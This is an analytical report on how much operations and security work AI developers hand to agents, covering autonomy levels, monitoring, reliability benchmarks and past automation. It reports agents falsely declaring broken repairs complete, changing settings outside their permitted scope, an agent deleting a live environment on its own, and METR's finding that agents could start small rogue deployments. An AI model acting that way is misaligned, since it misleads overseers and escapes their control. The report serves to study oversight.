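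METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

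These findings suggest that an agent can start unauthorized work without being in charge of operations. The danger was limited because people could investigate and shut things down. A developer that handed those two jobs to the same agents would lose the main protection METR identified.

Readers can't determine from METR's public findings which company had handed over the most to AI, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies could also redact private information or leave the pilot without anyone outside knowing. METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

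METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but doesn't appear to have published one by early November. It did publish narrower work on individual companies. In October it estimated that 75 to 94 percent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

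In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people still controlled the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

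METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, defined as automated research doubling the pace of AI progress. A company could cross that threshold while engineers still approved every change to its clusters, so neither assessment measures how much of its operations Anthropic had handed to AI.

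### Security operations

Developers have good reason to say little about how they defend themselves, because attackers would read it too. A lack of public detail is therefore weak evidence that people, rather than AI, still do the security work.

Anthropic uses agents in security. Its guide for security chiefs, *Zero risk isn't the job*, lists an incident-response agent and a ticket-triage agent among those with single-purpose identities and least privilege. Narrow permissions limit the harm such an agent can do, but they don't determine its level of autonomy, because an agent that can only suspend accounts could still do so without asking for approval.

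Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents is a clearer case of alert triage. AI models read records of what internal agents did and flag suspicious actions. AI then filters out common false alarms and summarizes the most worrying cases. Researchers examine about 50 of these a week and escalate some, according to Mowshowitz. This is L1 because people decide what to do about each case, but they depend heavily on AI to choose which cases they see. The filter also discards some real problems.

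Anthropic plans to go further by keeping central logs of all critical AI development and having AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". Mowshowitz calls its progress toward this and related goals marginal. If Anthropic succeeds, AI will do most of the monitoring, though people could still decide how to respond. Such monitoring would resemble the AI surveillance that Dean's *Security Forecast* expects at OpenBrain in 2028.

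There is less evidence about access decisions. At OpenAI, GPT-4 could suggest roles but not grant them. The company forecast in 2026 that models would "soon" drive most security work, which implies that they didn't yet. At Anthropic, Claude's risk ratings influence which projects go live but don't give it control over anyone's permissions.

### Levels by developer

Google assigned its own levels, and the others in this table are interpretations. "Not checked" doesn't mean that a company has disclosed nothing.

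| Developer | Function | Level | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investigating and repairing build failures | L1 | Anthropic on its on-call agent, undated |
| Anthropic | Deciding which build alerts can wait | L3, within written criteria | Anthropic on its on-call agent, undated |
| Anthropic | Expanding or reversing feature releases | L3 on at least one team | Anthropic on its on-call agent, undated |
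| Anthropic | Reviewing code changes | L3 for much of the code, with human review of critical code | Clinton, undated; Mowshowitz on the August 2026 report |
| Anthropic | Triaging alerts about its own agents | L1 | Mowshowitz on the August 2026 report |
| Anthropic | Responding to security incidents | Uses an agent, level unclear | Anthropic's guide for security chiefs, undated |
| Anthropic | Granting access | Unclear | None |
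| Google | Repairing production incidents | L2 for critical operations, L3 for minor incidents | Papapanagiotou and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Google | Security operations | Not checked | None |
| OpenAI | Granting access | L1 | OpenAI on its research infrastructure, 2024 |
| OpenAI | Other operations | Not checked | None |
| Meta | All operations | Not checked | None |
| xAI | All operations | Not checked | None |

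The L3 entries mostly involve actions that are frequent and easy to reverse. Filtering alerts is a partial exception, because missing an alert may allow damage before anyone notices. No entry shows AI at L4 or in control of permissions.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Anthropic's account of the on-call agent ends with instructions for setting one up and a link to its sales team, and the guide for security chiefs is written for the people who decide whether to buy. Because Anthropic is selling the product, it has a reason to choose its most successful team as the example. The account covers one engineering team, so it doesn't show that the rest of Anthropic works the same way.

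A company that sells agents may exaggerate how much they do, but it also wants customers to believe the agents are under control. So we can't treat Anthropic's statement that people merge every fix as an admission against its interest. The account of the accident on the sensitive cluster is much more credible in this respect, because it makes both the agents and the company look bad. By November, Anthropic also had more reason than usual to protect its image, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

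Employees' impressions are a poor guide to how fast a company is changing. The Indian Express reported that, in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR found that the company's benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, since a person's output can grow twelvefold while shortages of computing power or slow experiments hold the company back. Still, an estimate of the company's pace based on its employees' impressions would have been far too high, and an engineer's impression that an agent has taken over the night shift deserves similar caution.

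METR is more independent, though not completely. It takes no payment for its assessments, but Scripps News notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Anthropic had the right to redact private information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

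## Whether agents are reliable enough to run production systems

Most of the actions that Anthropic and Google let agents take on their own are easy to undo. Before letting agents do more, a developer needs to know how often they make mistakes and how much damage each mistake can do. Agents are already excellent at reading logs, and by late 2026 the best could repair more than half the faults in a difficult test. That success rate is still far too low for an agent with broad permissions and no supervision.

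### The arithmetic of reliability

A service with a 99.9 percent availability target can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Human engineers can exceed that limit even when no AI is involved. OpenAI's engineers caused an outage in December 2024 that lasted more than four hours, which would use up over five months of the allowance.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 actions, causing one incident a day. If each incident takes the whole service down for half an hour, the agent causes 15 hours of downtime a month, about 21 times the allowance. To stay within the allowance, it could make a harmful mistake only once in about 21,000 actions, even if nothing else caused downtime.

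If each action instead affects only one server in a hundred, a mistake makes 1 percent of requests fail. Thirty such mistakes do as much harm as nine minutes of total downtime. The agent could then make a mistake once in about 200 actions and still meet the target. Limiting each action to a hundredth of the servers therefore helps as much as making the agent a hundred times more accurate, and engineers already know how to do it.

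This calculation assumes that mistakes happen one at a time. Copies of the same model may misread an alert in the same way, and a hundred small mistakes at once could add up to a full outage. Google's rules, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe them, require circuit breakers that stop an agent caught in a runaway loop, and tools that can't take down production on their own, no matter who uses them.

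Minutes of downtime are also a poor measure of some kinds of harm. A company can't get its secrets back by reversing the change that exposed them, and it may never recover data that an agent deletes along with the backups. An agent that can expose secrets or delete both data and backups needs to be far more reliable than one that can only restart servers.

### What engineers have found in practice

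Alex Palcuie works on the team that keeps Claude running. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk at the QCon London software conference, he said people often ask him whether Claude now fixes its own incidents. "It's a no," he answered. He pointed out that his team was still hiring, even though Anthropic has unlimited use of its own models and the researchers who train them sit nearby.

Palcuie does think Claude is superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, users of Claude Opus 4.5 started getting server errors, and he asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds it found a bug in the image-processing code. That code had been live for weeks, so Claude looked at the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts had started sending them at roughly the same time.

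Claude then searched for similar accounts and found about 4,000, created at nine a minute, most of which had never sent a request. It told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a bug to another team instead of calling in the staff who handle account abuse.

Claude does much worse when it has to work out what caused a failure. Anthropic's servers keep a cache of intermediate results so that they don't have to reprocess a whole prompt for every new word of an answer. If they lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double just as the errors appear. Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had grown and that Anthropic needed more servers, when the engineers needed to find out what happened to the cache.

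Palcuie corrected this mistake six or seven times. He could add a note to Claude's standing instructions, but he expects Claude would still confuse correlation with causation in other situations. He also thinks a new team member would immediately believe the wrong diagnosis. At L2, that person's approval would provide little protection.

Agents could make this problem worse by taking over the easy incidents. Engineers learn how a system fails by fixing it, and Palcuie worries that they will be unprepared for a big failure that the model can't handle. He hasn't settled on an answer. His account is one engineer's experience, but he has little reason to understate what his employer's product can do. Anthropic's later on-call agent also leaves repairs to engineers.

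In an A/B test, Google compared incidents where engineers received an AI-written hypothesis about the cause with incidents where they didn't. The average time to mitigate an incident was 10 percent shorter with the hypothesis. If Google assigned incidents to the two groups at random, the hypotheses probably caused the improvement.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report a much larger reduction, about 44 percent, from dashboards that AI assembles for each incident, which would shorten an hour-long incident to 34 minutes. But the figure covers only "supported incidents", and they don't explain what they compared these with. Google's product teams have built more than a hundred specialized diagnostic tools for the dashboards, and the incidents these tools cover may be familiar ones that engineers would have fixed faster anyway.

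The 10 percent figure is therefore better evidence of what AI caused, even though the dashboards may well help more. Neither figure measures how well an agent would do alone, because engineers still chose the repairs.

### Tests of diagnosis and repair

Models know a great deal about operations. Rootly, which sells an AI tool for handling incidents, reports in *Claude Sonnet 4.6* that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.7 percent on a test of skills such as understanding infrastructure code and cloud settings. The test doesn't require a model to investigate or repair a live system, and models do much worse on tests that do.

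Early tests of live repair were hard for the agents of the time but had weaknesses. In *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025), agents resolved only 11.4 percent of SRE scenarios. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) later reported that 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems could be "solved" by repeatedly restarting programs until the alert cleared. In ITBench and a similar benchmark, AIOpsLab, an agent could also find the program causing the fault and switch it off.

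Other benchmarks avoid these problems by having agents only diagnose failures from recorded data. OpenRCA has 335 such cases. In ITBench-AA, a newer version of ITBench's SRE test, an agent gets the logs, alerts and other records from 59 incidents and must identify the components that caused each one. An agent that misses any of the causes scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all but also names an equal number of components that weren't causes, it scores 50 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score in late November 2026, at 56.2 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

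To make live testing more realistic, Clark and colleagues built 90 problems, including failing disks, operating system faults and failures with several causes. They also tested agents with unrelated disturbances in the background. In results from May 2026, the best agent at diagnosis was right 72.6 percent of the time, and the best at repair succeeded 78.5 percent of the time. No agent did both in more than 60.7 percent of attempts.

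Agents repaired 22 to 62 percent of the failures they had misdiagnosed, depending on the agent and the conditions. Sometimes an agent recognized a symptom and applied a familiar remedy, and sometimes it kept trying until something worked. That can be good enough for a minor fault, but it's much less acceptable if each failed attempt changes a live system that customers are using.

Agents did worse on unfamiliar failures. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, both diagnosed and repaired 61 percent of problems taken from older benchmarks but only 28 percent of those with new kinds of failure. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 13 problems of the new kind, and Claude Code scored 49 percent on them when background disturbances were added, which should have made the task harder. When a disk returned occasional errors, the agents described by Clark and colleagues blamed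 the application and never proposed checking the disk.

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in October. They deployed realistic applications, introduced faults and gave each agent an hour to repair them with limited permissions. An automated checker then tested whether the application stayed healthy under continuing traffic and whether the repair lasted, for instance by restarting the affected program. It also checked whether the agent had damaged protected data or changed anything outside the task's permitted scope. An agent had to pass all the checks.

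GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 64.3 percent. Across all ten models, agents typically took the first correct action within about three minutes. They took every action in the reference solution in 55 percent of attempts, but only 59 percent of those attempts passed. Some agents stopped before the application had recovered, for example while a backlog of work remained. Others made a correct repair and then spoiled it by changing something else.

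These mistakes would be easy to miss in production. When agents carried out only part of the solution to a problem with several faults, they declared the work complete 92 percent of the time, although only 2.5 percent of these repairs passed. An engineer who relied on an agent's own report would often believe that a broken system was fixed. Google's AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears, which is better than trusting the agent, but a cleared alert alone wouldn't reveal a repair that fails at the next restart.

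In about 15 percent of all attempts, the agent failed after changing a setting that the task didn't permit it to change. More than half of these changes were in a different part of the application from the fault. A gateway like Google's Actus could refuse such changes, and the agent would fail without doing damage. But agents also took permitted actions at the wrong moment, and a gateway can't easily refuse those.

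These results may understate how agents would do on ordinary work, because Fu and colleagues aimed their 20 tasks at weaknesses of leading models, whereas much of an on-call engineer's work is routine. But people can do very well on hard operations tasks. In DBA-Bench, which Fu and colleagues cite, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of failures and the best automated system repaired 17.9 percent.

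Real engineers also have to handle several failures at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this in September by putting them in charge of live applications for 90 minutes. About 60 faults appeared in the first hour, and around six were usually active at a time. Every two minutes, an agent received the full history of alerts and had less than two minutes to respond. Each fault disappeared on its own after 4 to 12 minutes, so agents got no credit for late repairs.

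The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, earning most of its points by grouping alerts correctly and finding causes. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults in time. A set of fixed rules with no language model came second overall and had the highest repair rate. Some agents harmed users more than doing nothing would have, by 50 percent in the worst case.

This was a deliberately extreme test, and Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead of the strongest ones. None of the ten methods they compared was a human team, so we don't know how well engineers would have done. One agent did much better with only five or ten faults per run, although those runs differed in other ways too. The result gives good reason to doubt that agents could handle a major outage, when many alerts arrive together, but it isn't good evidence about how they would do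 when there are few alerts.

| Test | Date of result | What the agent must do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha et al. | 2025 | Resolve SRE scenarios | 11.4% |
| Clark and colleagues | May 2026 | Diagnose and repair a live system | 60.7% |
| Tian and colleagues | September 2026 | Handle overlapping faults continuously | 41.3 out of 100 |
| Fu and colleagues | October 2026 | Make a safe and lasting repair | 64.3% |
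| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Find the causes in recorded data | 56.2% |

The scores are not comparable with each other, because the tests define success differently and used different models.

### Security work

Investigating a security alert takes many of the same skills as diagnosing an outage. Palcuie's New Year's Eve case involved both, since Claude started by looking into server errors and ended up finding suspected fraud. Deciding which alerts to ignore is a different problem, because real attacks are rare and attackers try to look harmless.

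Suppose a company gets 10,000 security alerts a day, of which 10 come from real attacks. An agent dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms and passes on 95 percent of the real attacks. People then have to examine about 110 alerts a day instead of 10,000. But the agent dismisses a real attack every two days on average, and people may not notice unless they check some of the dismissed alerts.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the agent, an attacker who makes 14 attempts will probably succeed at least once. A careful attacker could do better by learning what kind of activity the agent ignores. Ordinary faults, such as disk failures, don't adapt to the agent's weaknesses, so a high score on handling them is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with security.

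In 2025, agents resolved 25.2 percent of ITBench's security and compliance scenarios, more than twice their success rate on its SRE scenarios. But this result is old and a poor guide to how well agents separate attacks from false alarms.

Models can differ sharply in security knowledge even when they score similarly on other topics. In Rootly's test, Claude Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 scored the same on Amazon's networking services, but on the security of Amazon's S3 storage service, Opus scored 92 percent and Sonnet 76 percent. On the system that manages permissions, Opus scored 92 percent and Sonnet 85 percent. Even Opus got about one permissions question in 13 wrong, which is a strong reason to have someone check its changes to access rules.

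### Half the time and four times in five

METR measures agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The best-known version uses a 50 percent success rate. Palcuie showed METR's chart at the end of his talk as a reason to expect that agents might one day handle incidents by themselves. But a company would not let an agent run its clusters if half of the agent's repairs failed. METR also reports the horizon at an 80 percent success rate, which is closer to what operations require, and that horizon is much shorter.

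Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of work. It would then succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person just under four hours.

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

In this model, an agent whose 50 percent horizon doubled every four months would take more than two years to go from 99 percent success on ten-minute tasks to 99 percent on 12-hour tasks. Real agents don't make mistakes at a constant rate, so the table is only an illustration. Still, headlines about agents doing a day's work can be true even if those agents are unreliable at ten-minute repairs.

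A time horizon also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. An agent that fails a programming test usually leaves a program that doesn't work, but a failed repair can leave a live system worse than before, or appear to work until the next restart. For operations, it would be more useful to know how often an agent fails without detecting it and how often its failures do damage.

Giving agents more time to think may not help much. Eight of the models that Fu and colleagues tested had the same five settings for reasoning effort. Between the lowest and highest settings, their average success rate rose from 39 to 44 percent, while the average cost of an attempt more than doubled. Agents that finished soon after their last correct action tended to do better than those that kept working. An agent that can work for longer might therefore still fail because it continues after it should have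 stopped.

### When agents broke live systems

The best-known accident at a large cloud provider involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. In early 2026 the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in mid-December 2025, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. These people said engineers had let Kiro make changes and it had decided on its own to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

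Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. The engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the AI tools' involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

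Both accounts can be true. Correct permissions would have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment, and with better judgment it might not have tried. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but that doesn't mean a person would have been as likely to do it. Amazon also has an interest in defending a tool it sells.

Limits on how far a failure can spread also seem to have worked for the company as a whole, since the interruption stayed within one service and one region. For that service in that region, however, a 13-hour outage would use up 18 months of the downtime allowed by a 99.9 percent availability target.

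The Financial Times reported at least one other incident involving Amazon's AI tools, which Amazon said did not affect a service that customers use. Amazon says it has since added numerous safeguards. Clark and colleagues also cite a March 2026 Business Insider report that Amazon had tightened its controls on code after several outages, including one caused by AI.

The accidental deletion of jobs on Anthropic's sensitive cluster followed a similar pattern. Neither agent was trying to do harm, and both cases differed from the 2026 incidents in which agents attacked outside systems. Better permissions are probably a quicker way to prevent such accidents than better models. We can't estimate how often agents break things from a few reported accidents, because nobody publishes how many changes agents make without trouble.

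### How fast the gap is narrowing

Agents have improved quickly on simple failures. In 2025, the agents in ITBench resolved about 11 percent of SRE scenarios. By May 2026, the Stratus agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 83 percent of the problems that Clark and colleagues had taken from ITBench and AIOpsLab. The two tests used different selections of problems and different scoring, so comparing them doesn't measure progress precisely, but the improvement is probably real.

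Progress on harder diagnosis has been slower. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) reported a top score of 47 percent, from Claude Opus 4.7, at its release in May 2026. Six months later the top score was about nine points higher. At that rate it would take almost two more years to reach 90 percent, but the top score can jump when a new model appears.

Some new models improve much more than others. In Fu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 passed 36 percent of the time on average, and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 54 percent. GPT-6 Sol passed only 39 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Sol cost half as much per token. GPT-6 Astra passed 59 percent of the time but costs more than GPT-6 Sol.

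The newer of the two Opus models still had a failure rate of 46 percent, down from 64 percent for the older one, a cut of a little over a quarter. If each new version cut failures by the same proportion, getting the rate below 1 percent would take about 12 more versions, or three years at four versions a year. Training aimed directly at operations could make it faster, but the last few failures could be harder to remove than the first.

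A developer that promotes agents one type of repair at a time, as Google plans to do, could hand over common repairs sooner, but unfamiliar failures would take longer. In Clark and colleagues' test, no agent both diagnosed and repaired more than half of the new kinds of failure.

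## How long earlier operations took to automate

Better models would remove one obstacle to a handover, but companies have often been slow to automate work that machines could already do. The Bell System, AT&T's network of American telephone companies, took decades to connect most of its calls without an operator. But Facebook put most of its servers under automatic repair in about two years.

One way to compare such cases is to count the years from the first working system to the point where most of the work ran without human approval. That point roughly corresponds to reaching L3 on Google's scale for more than half of a task. The measure ignores the last few holdouts, which can take decades longer. Companies rarely record either date precisely, so most of the durations below are estimates.

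### Telephone switching

In early telephone exchanges, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and later versions let callers dial without an operator. AT&T didn't open its first dial exchange until 1919, and it replaced its last local operators in 1978, according to Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Dial service covered 32 percent of AT&T's Bell System by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. If coverage grew evenly between those years, it passed 50 percent around 1936, 47 years after Strowger's invention and 17 years after AT&T's first dial exchange.

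Much of the wait before 1919 was for the technology to become good enough. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that automatic switching brought no real savings and no better service than operators gave. The machines took about another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T began recommending them for large cities with several exchanges, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators.

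By then AT&T also had a labor problem. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Big cities therefore needed more operators per call, and better ones. AT&T hired mostly young women, and according to a warning from 1930, it would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years if it kept growing at the same rate.

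AT&T couldn't simply replace its operators with machines, because so much of its business depended on the operators' work. They timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped confused callers. A dial exchange needed new equipment, new handsets and new directories, and the public had to learn to dial. Callers in large cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, but they couldn't dial a name on a dial with only numbers. AT&T eventually added letters next to the numbers so callers could dial the start of the name.

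Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to explain why a company might not automate such a task even when a machine does it more cheaply. Suppose billing requires both clerks and operators, and costs a dollar per customer before any savings. Automating either job saves 10 cents. Doing both jobs the same way, whether by hand or by machine, saves 15 cents because they fit together. Billing therefore costs 85 cents when both jobs are done by hand. If the company automates only the operators' job, it saves 10 cents but loses the 15-cent saving, so the cost rises to 90 cents. If it automates both, the cost falls to 65 cents. The company therefore has to automate both jobs at once to save money, and it may wait years until the savings justify the investment.

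Distrust of the machines also slowed automation. Bell managers thought machines couldn't match the flexibility and service of human operators, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. AT&T had to persuade the managers of its local companies that the machines were reliable and would save money. Automation took so long to finish after 1940 because dial equipment was useful mainly for handling the complexity of big cities and was worth much less in small towns.

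Dial service also left a lot of work to people. In cities of up to 100,000 people, switching to dial cut the number of operators by nearly half. The rest still handled jobs like long-distance calls and requests for information. The share of the system on dial therefore overstates how much of the operators' work had been automated.

### Repairing servers and clusters

Facebook's automatic repair system, FBAR, began as scripts that one engineer wrote in his spare time because there were too many small failures for people to fix by hand. A couple of years later, according to Facebook, it managed more than half of the company's infrastructure. When a hard drive failed, FBAR confirmed the fault, took the server out of service and requested a new drive. After a technician replaced the drive, FBAR tested the server and returned it to service. Two engineers maintained FBAR, and Facebook estimated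 that it did the work of about 200 administrators.

By the common measure, that is about two years, although "more than half" refers to the machines FBAR covered and may not match its share of the repair work. Facebook automated at this pace mainly because the number of servers was growing faster than its staff could handle. Mistakes also did little harm, because Facebook had designed its services so that losing a server usually had little or no effect on users. Few people had to agree to the change, and the engineer wrote that there was very little bureaucracy and that tools that worked were adopted quickly.

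Facebook was more careful when it extended automatic repair from single servers to whole racks. Running the same scripts on many machines at once was unsafe because several servers might each find a replacement and together leave a service short of capacity. The new software, which Facebook called "intentionally conservative", therefore checks first whether the remaining servers can carry the load, and leaves the job to people if they can't. Years later, Facebook (2020) described limits on how many servers could be under repair at once.

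By 2018 software was also repairing most of Facebook's network. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza, Xu and colleagues, 2018) reports that in one month that spring, software fixed 99.7 percent of failures in the switches that connect racks of servers. It fixed only 75 percent in the core devices that link data centers, because many of those ran vendors' software that didn't work with the repair system. Half of the automated repairs consisted of turning a port off and on again. In more than 8 percent, the software collected details of the fault and called a technician, so these figures slightly overstate how much it fixed.

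The software mainly handled familiar failures. An article from Facebook in the computing magazine ACM Queue described the company's infrastructure as "largely self-healing" when machines failed, but incidents still dropped when employees stopped making changes, as they did at Christmas. Meza and colleagues found that misconfiguration and software bugs caused about twice as many network incidents as faulty hardware.

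Google automated one job even faster because people couldn't do it quickly enough. Its advertising database had a main copy, and engineers needed 30 to 90 minutes to switch that role to a copy on another machine. In late 2008 Google tried running the database on Borg, its cluster scheduler, which might move a program once or twice a week. To meet the database's availability target, each switch had to take less than 30 seconds. In 2009 the team finished a program that met this limit 95 percent of the time, and the team's routine work later fell by 95 percent, according to Google. The handover probably took about a year, though Google doesn't say when it finished moving the database. Google also had to change every application that used the database so that it could tolerate interruptions. The same kind of linked change had slowed AT&T, but Google could edit the applications' code.

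Preparing new clusters for use went much less smoothly. The job took six weeks or more, and some services had over a hundred components to configure. Scripts cut the time to a week or two. Google later had a specialist team run them, and the engineers who understood each service stopped maintaining its scripts. With over a thousand changes a day to the systems involved, the scripts fell out of date, and the work became slow and unreliable again. It improved after each service's own team took charge of its part. Google gives no dates for most of this, so the total time is unknown, but the case shows that a company can lose some of the gains from automating a task.

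Another of Google's scripts treated any machine whose first disk was unused as empty. Engineers had deliberately left that disk unused on the machines in a cluster that stored petabytes of data, so the script wiped the whole cluster. Google avoided a disaster because it had live copies elsewhere.

### Data center cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI lab DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the fans and other equipment that cool Google's data centers. DeepMind announced that the system had cut the cooling bill by 40 percent. Operators decided whether to follow each recommendation, so this was L1. By August 2018 AI was controlling the cooling directly at several data centers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). That is roughly L3, so Google skipped L2.

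*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators asked for the change, telling the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Every five minutes, the new system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different actions would affect energy use. It discards low-confidence actions and picks the most efficient remaining action that meets the operators' safety limits. A separate control system at the data center checks that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

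Those checks are among eight safeguards. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the cooling system returns to a neutral state, and operators can switch back to conventional rules at any time. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, which reduced the energy savings. Savings were 12 percent when direct control began and about 30 percent nine months later. The 40 percent figure came from the earlier system, possibly with a different baseline, so it can't be used to calculate how much Google gave up for safety.

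At the sites involved, the handover took about two years at most. Gamble and Gao don't say what share of Google's data centers had made the change, so it is unknown when AI began running most of the company's cooling. Trust was probably the main obstacle, and frequent feedback made it easier to build. A system that acts every five minutes makes 300 decisions in 25 hours, whereas a rare kind of server failure might take years to happen 300 times. Cooling decisions five minutes apart are very similar, though, so a day of them is much weaker evidence than 300 separate incidents.

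### Response in corporate security centers

Large companies usually run a security operations center, where analysts investigate alerts and respond to attacks. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), published by a security training institute, 13 percent of organizations said they had fully integrated automated response into their operations, 66 percent had done so partly, and 15 percent had none. Full integration was at 16 percent a year earlier, but the survey had only about 300 respondents, so the drop could easily be chance. Among large enterprises, at least 24 percent had full integration.

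A survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security tools, found a similar pattern. Of the security professionals surveyed, 14 percent said AI could take some corrective actions on its own, 70 percent said it needed human approval, and 13 percent said it only made recommendations. Executives were more likely than other staff to think their AI acted independently, so a survey of executives alone would overstate how common this is.

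Swimlane's *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* gives a higher number, putting adoption of automated incident response at 39 percent, though some of the adopted tools may still require an analyst's approval. Swimlane also reports that 63 percent of respondents saw significant shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats. It concludes that the other 37 percent trust AI, which doesn't follow, because some of them may have no opinion or no experience with it.

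This handover isn't finished by the common measure, and it has no clear starting date because companies automated different responses at different times. The surveys also count organizations, but the measure is based on work. Suppose a company's mail filter blocks 10,000 malicious messages a day without human approval, and analysts approve five account suspensions. Software then carries out 99.95 percent of the responses by itself, but people still decide the ones that could stop an employee from working.

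Lemon attributes the low rate of full automation to caution about false positives and harm to the business. Other SANS surveys fit that explanation. SANS found that in 2024 organizations most often automated their response to phishing messages, at 52 percent, and a company can usually restore a message it removed by mistake. Lack of tools seems to matter less. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that 79 percent of respondents used AI or machine learning but only 36 percent had built it into a defined workflow. The foreword to Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) says that security centers adapt "in years" and that deliberate change is often the right kind.

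### The cases side by side

| Case | First working system | Most work without approval | Years | What mainly set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell telephone switching | 1889, or 1919 within AT&T | About 1936 | 47, or 17 within AT&T | Technical readiness, then links to other tasks |
| Facebook server repair | A couple of years before the end date | About 2011 | About 2 | Too few staff, cheap mistakes |
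| Google database failover | Late 2008 | 2009 or soon after | About 1 | A time limit people couldn't meet |
| Google data center cooling | 2016 | By August 2018 at some sites | At most about 2 | Trust, helped by fast feedback |
| Corporate security response | Unclear | Not yet at most companies | Unfinished | Cost of false alarms, trust |

The telephone case fits the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect in *AI as Normal Technology*, and the server cases fit a fast handover. Counting from 2026, AI agents would be doing most operations work without approval by 2028 at Facebook's pace, or by 2043 at AT&T's pace after 1919. That range is too wide for a forecast, so it matters which case a frontier developer resembles.

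### Why agents could move faster

When AT&T automated its switchboards, it had to replace handsets and directories because the machines couldn't connect a caller who asked for an exchange by name. An AI agent needs no special hardware of this kind. It can read the same logs as an engineer, type the same commands and answer questions in the same chat channel, so the people around it can mostly carry on as before. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, the penalty for automating one job without changing the jobs around it would then be small. They also point out that some AI tools, such as fraud detection for payments, fit into existing work with little change.

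A developer could also give every cluster a new agent within days, much faster than AT&T could convert its exchanges to dial, because each conversion needed new equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross identified 688 American cities where at least one exchange had switched to dial by April 1940. A developer's clusters are also few and very large, like the big cities where dial service paid off first.

Frontier developers resemble Google and Facebook in writing many of their own tools. An agent might avoid the decay that ruined Google's cluster scripts, because it could read about a renamed setting and adjust. Anthropic changed its mind about how much access to give Claude in a year or less, as quickly as the fast cases in the table, though giving an AI access to a system is a much smaller step than having it do most of the work there.

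### Why security decisions could stay slow

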